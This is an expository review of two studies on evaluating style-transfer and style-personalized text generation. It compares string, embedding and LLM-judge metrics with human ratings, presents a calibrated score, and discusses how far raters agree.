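Jangra and de Wynter (2026), in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, collected separate human ratings of style and facts on a much larger scale. For each item in their collection, a language model rewrites one text in the style of another, chosen at random. Most of the style samples are short stories from Reddit, while the content comes from stories, Wikipedia, reviews and news. Because the pairing is random, a candidate usually can't match both texts by repeating one subject.

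The collection has 10,038 items in ten languages, each with two candidates. Three people rated every candidate on four qualities:

- Style: does it sound like the style sample?
- Factual accuracy: does it keep to the content text?
- Leakage: does it bring in content from the style sample?
- Usability: is it a useful rewrite?

Leakage differs from other factual errors because its source is known to be the style sample. If the style sample is a letter about a sick dog and the content text describes the drug trial, a dog among the patients in the generated text is leakage. An invented hospital would be a factual error but not leakage.

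The 32 metrics were six simple string comparisons, such as edit distance (the number of character changes needed to turn one text into another), five embedding models and 21 judge models. On the roughly 1,000 items set aside for testing, the highest rank correlation with human ratings was 0.76 for leakage, 0.52 for usability, 0.50 for factual accuracy and 0.40 for style.

Some of the strongest judges did badly on style. GPT-5.5 reached 0.07 and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.10, while Gemma 4 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, reached 0.39. The two proprietary judges scored 0.73 and 0.76 on leakage, so they could read the texts and follow the task.

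Disagreement between raters explains only a little of the shortfall. Their average alpha for style was 0.76. Treating that as the reliability R of one rater, the average of three raters has a reliability of

3R / (1 + 2R) = 2.28 / 2.52 = 0.90

A perfect style score could then still correlate with the average rating at about √0.90, or 0.95. The best metric is far below that.

Easier comparisons didn't improve agreement on style much either. Jangra and de Wynter picked out pairs of candidates whose average ratings differed by at least two points and checked whether each metric gave the higher score to the candidate the raters preferred. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Several judges scored above 0.9 on leakage. On style, the best score was 0.52, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.01.

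### From a correlation to a calibrated score

Jangra and de Wynter argue that a correlation can be a poor guide to a metric's usefulness. It assumes that the metric and the human ratings are related in a consistent way, and it doesn't show how close the metric comes to a human rater. Their alternative has four steps, which they repeat for each language and each quality:

1. Convert the metric's output to the raters' scale. Judge models already use that scale, so their marks stay as they are.
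2. Train a small prediction model, made of 300 decision trees, to predict the human rating from the metric's output.
3. Predict the ratings of texts that the prediction model hasn't seen, and measure the average size of its errors.
4. Compare those errors with the errors of a constant guess and of a human rater.

The calibrated score is

Ψ = (E_guess − E_metric) / (E_guess − E_human)

E_guess is the average error from always guessing the mean rating. E_human is the average error when one rater's mark is used to predict the consensus of the other two. A metric scores 0 if it does no better than guessing the mean, and 1 if it predicts the consensus as well as a typical rater.

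Suppose guessing the mean is off by 1.2 points on average, a human rater is off by 0.6, and a metric is off by 0.9. The metric closes half of the gap between guessing the mean and the human rater, so Ψ = (1.2 − 0.9)/(1.2 − 0.6) = 0.5.

The table compares the correlations for style with the calibrated scores. LaBSE is an embedding model trained to match meaning across languages, and verbatim overlap measures text copied word for word.

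| Metric | Style, correlation | Style, calibrated | Facts, calibrated | Leakage, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Verbatim overlap | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| LaBSE | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| All metrics combined | – | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

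Calibration reverses the ranking on style. Verbatim overlap and LaBSE had almost no correlation with the ratings before calibration, but now have the highest scores of any single metric that covers all ten languages. Gemma 4 12B falls behind both of them and GPT-5.5.

### Why simple metrics catch up

Much of the change comes from treating each language separately. LaBSE's correlation with style was positive in most languages but strongly negative in Frisian and Japanese, so the average was close to zero. A metric that correlates at 0.4 in half of the languages and −0.4 in the other half has an average correlation of 0, although it is informative in all of them. The prediction model fits the direction for each language, so it can use that information. GPT-5.5's rise from 0.07 to 0.37 suggests that the relationship between its marks and human ratings also varies by language.

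It isn't clear why the direction changes. Readers of different languages may have different ideas of a good imitation. Or some raters may have used the scale backwards, since a high mark was good for style but bad for the other three qualities. Calibration would hide this mistake by reversing the metric to match the ratings.

Decision trees can also learn relations that a correlation misses. For example, raters might give their best style marks to texts that share a few phrases with the style sample, and low marks to texts that share none or copy whole passages. The correlation between style marks and verbatim overlap could then be near zero, but a tree can learn that moderate overlap gets the highest marks.

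These results show that verbatim overlap helps to predict the marks people gave to these particular texts, not that it measures style. Nine language models of very different strength wrote the candidates, so a simple count might help the trees identify a weak model's output and predict a low mark. Jangra and de Wynter kept the two candidates for each item together when they split the texts into training and test sets, but the same language models wrote texts in both sets. Leaving one language model's texts out of the training set would show how much the score depends on identifying which model wrote a text.

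Leakage could also influence the style ratings. The style sample and the content text usually have different subjects, so a candidate resembles the sample in meaning mainly when it has borrowed some of the sample's content. Raters may have rewarded that borrowing as good imitation or penalized it, and LaBSE could predict their style ratings in either case.

### Combining the metrics

Combining all the available metrics raised the calibrated style score from 0.43 to 0.78. The gains were smaller for factual accuracy, where the best single metric with full coverage scored 0.50 and the combination scored 0.61, and for leakage, where the score rose from 0.73 to 0.79.

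| Metrics combined | Style | Facts | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| String comparisons | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| String comparisons and embeddings | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Open judge models | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Proprietary judge models | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| All judge models | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Everything | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

Combining metrics helps most with style, because edit distance, a meaning embedding and a judge can each pick up a little of what people notice that the others miss. For leakage, one metric often provides most of the information, so the others add little. The metrics in the second row of the table are useful on a small budget because they cost almost nothing to run and together do better on style than any single judge.

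A good style embedding may agree with readers more than these averages suggest. One multilingual style embedding, which covered only French, Greek and Japanese, scored 0.59 on style. In those languages, LaBSE averaged 0.46 and verbatim overlap 0.48. The comparison is small, but it is one of the few signs in this study that training on style helps to predict how readers judge style.

### The limits of a calibrated score

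Calibration needs human ratings in every language. Jangra and de Wynter had about 100 test items per language, each with two candidates, and trained the prediction model on the ratings of roughly 160 texts at a time. A developer adopting the method would need to collect similar ratings for each quality, and probably more when a new system produces a different kind of text. The researchers also chose their prediction model by comparing 16 kinds on the same test items, which may have raised the final scores slightly.

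The average for style was 0.78, but the metrics failed in English. The two English style embeddings scored 0.02 and 0.03, and combining all the judges gave 0.00, as did combining the string comparisons and embeddings. Jangra and de Wynter attribute the low English scores to close agreement between raters and a narrow spread of marks. For style, the spread probably matters more. English style marks had a standard deviation of 0.82, compared with 1.37 across all languages, so guessing the mean already worked fairly well. Raters in Bengali and French agreed more closely about style than those in English, yet the metrics scored above zero in both languages.

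Most of the factual ratings were perfect, so there was little variation to predict. In Bengali, English, French and Korean, 84% to 94% of candidates received the best mark for factual accuracy or leakage. Each language had about 200 test candidates, so only about 12 to 32 had any fault. A low factual score in these languages may only mean that the prediction model had too few errors to learn from. The test is also weak evidence of how the metrics would perform on a system that makes many mistakes.

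Disagreement between raters can raise the calibrated score without any improvement in the metric. In the earlier example, the metric was off by 0.9 points and scored 0.5. If one rater had also differed from the others' consensus by 0.9, the same metric would have scored 0.3/0.3, or 1. Some scores for the usability ratings in Japanese rose above 1 because one rater often disagreed with the other two. Across the study, human agreement and calibrated scores had a rank correlation of −0.71, so a high score in one language doesn't mean that the metric works better there.

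The style samples were originally in English, and native speakers corrected machine translations of them. The corrections changed about a third of the characters in French but only around 1% in Frisian, Japanese and Slovenian. In those three languages, raters may have been comparing the candidates partly with the style of the translation program.

### Telling styles apart from a short sample

Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, tested metrics on a simpler question, with no human ratings. Given less than 1,500 words by an author and two other texts, which is closer in style? They used 636 items from eight kinds of writing, including reviews, emails, song lyrics, news and short stories. The wrong answer came from one of three places:

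- a different kind of writing by someone else
- the same kind of writing by a different author
- GPT-4o, writing without a sample of the author's style, when the right answer was GPT-4o's text on the same task written with one

| Measure | Different kind of writing | Different author | No style sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 86.9% | 70.0% | 63.1% |
| Conversation-controlled embedding | 91.0% | 67.0% | 55.8% |
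| StyleDistance | 92.6% | 66.5% | 57.5% |
| o4-mini as judge | 91.7% | 75.0% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 96.1% | 80.7% | 67.8% |
| Best weighted combination | 96.7% | 80.2% | 69.3% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Every measure in the table could distinguish a news report from a song lyric, but they did poorly at detecting whether GPT-4o had seen the author's writing, which is the comparison a developer of a writing assistant needs most.

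BLEU distinguishes between different authors surprisingly well for an overlap score. Differences in topic may have helped, since the researchers chose the wrong author at random. Topic helps much less in the last column, where both candidates respond to the same request, but BLEU still beat both style embeddings there. This may be because GPT-4o reused phrases from the author's sample that also appear in the author's other writing.

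Some small judges scored far below 50%. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 15.7% of the time on the easiest comparison, mainly because the prompt allowed it to answer "both" or "none", which counted as wrong. When Jangra and colleagues forced it to choose, its average accuracy over all three comparisons rose from 38% to 51%, about what random guessing would give.

Combining metrics helped less here than in the ten-language study. The best weighted combination, which gave more accurate metrics a larger vote, averaged 82.1% across the three comparisons, compared with 81.5% for GPT-4.1 alone. The difference is about 11 of 1,908 decisions, and the researchers had picked the best of many combinations. Combining metrics without a judge model gave a clearer gain, from 73.3% for BLEU alone to 78.0%.

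Short samples made the task harder. On Reddit posts, which averaged about 38 words, the best combination correctly identified the text written with a style sample only 53.6% of the time.

### How far do raters agree about style?

Human readers also found the last comparison hard. Jangra and colleagues showed three raters a sample of an author's writing and two texts by GPT-4o, one written with the sample and one without. The raters could choose either text, both, or neither, or say they couldn't tell the styles apart, and they most often chose both.

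Some pairs are easy to judge. One blogger, writing from Puerto Rico, signed off with "B EZ you all". GPT-4o's version with the sample opened with "What's up, everyone!" and used the same sign-off, while the version without it began by calling the move "both an exhilarating and challenging experience". But GPT-4o often failed to reproduce an author's ellipses, odd capitals and slang, which left less for readers to notice. If many pairs are equally close to the author's style, no metric could reach 100% agreement, and GPT-4.1's 67.8% may be nearer to the maximum than it seems.

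The raters agreed with one another 64% of the time on style and 78% on which text covered the requested content better. A month later, the same people rated 129 of the items again and agreed with one another 62% of the time on style and 74% on content. Agreement within the group was fairly stable, but these figures don't show whether each person gave the same answers twice.

These percentages include agreement by luck. With five equally popular answers, raters would agree 20% of the time by chance. Correcting for that gives

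(0.641 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.55

for style. Chance agreement is higher when one answer is more popular. If 60% of answers were "both" and the rest were evenly divided, raters would agree by chance 40% of the time, and the corrected figure would be only 0.40.

Agreement was closer in the ten-language study, with an average alpha of 0.76 for style and 0.79 for factual accuracy. Its raters scored each text on a scale, and alpha treats a one-point difference as a smaller disagreement than a four-point one. The candidates also came from nine models, so some were probably much worse than others and easier to score.

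On average, raters agreed less about style than about factual accuracy, but in Bengali, French and Korean they agreed more about style. Alpha for style ranged from 0.58 in Filipino to 0.95 in Bengali and French. The exceptions may be partly due to how rare factual errors were, because when nearly every text gets a perfect factual mark, a few disagreements can lower alpha sharply.

Raters in the 2025 study agreed even less when choosing a text to work from. They agreed 40% of the time, and 39% when they repeated the task a month later. None of them had written the samples, so their answers can't show which version the original author would have chosen.
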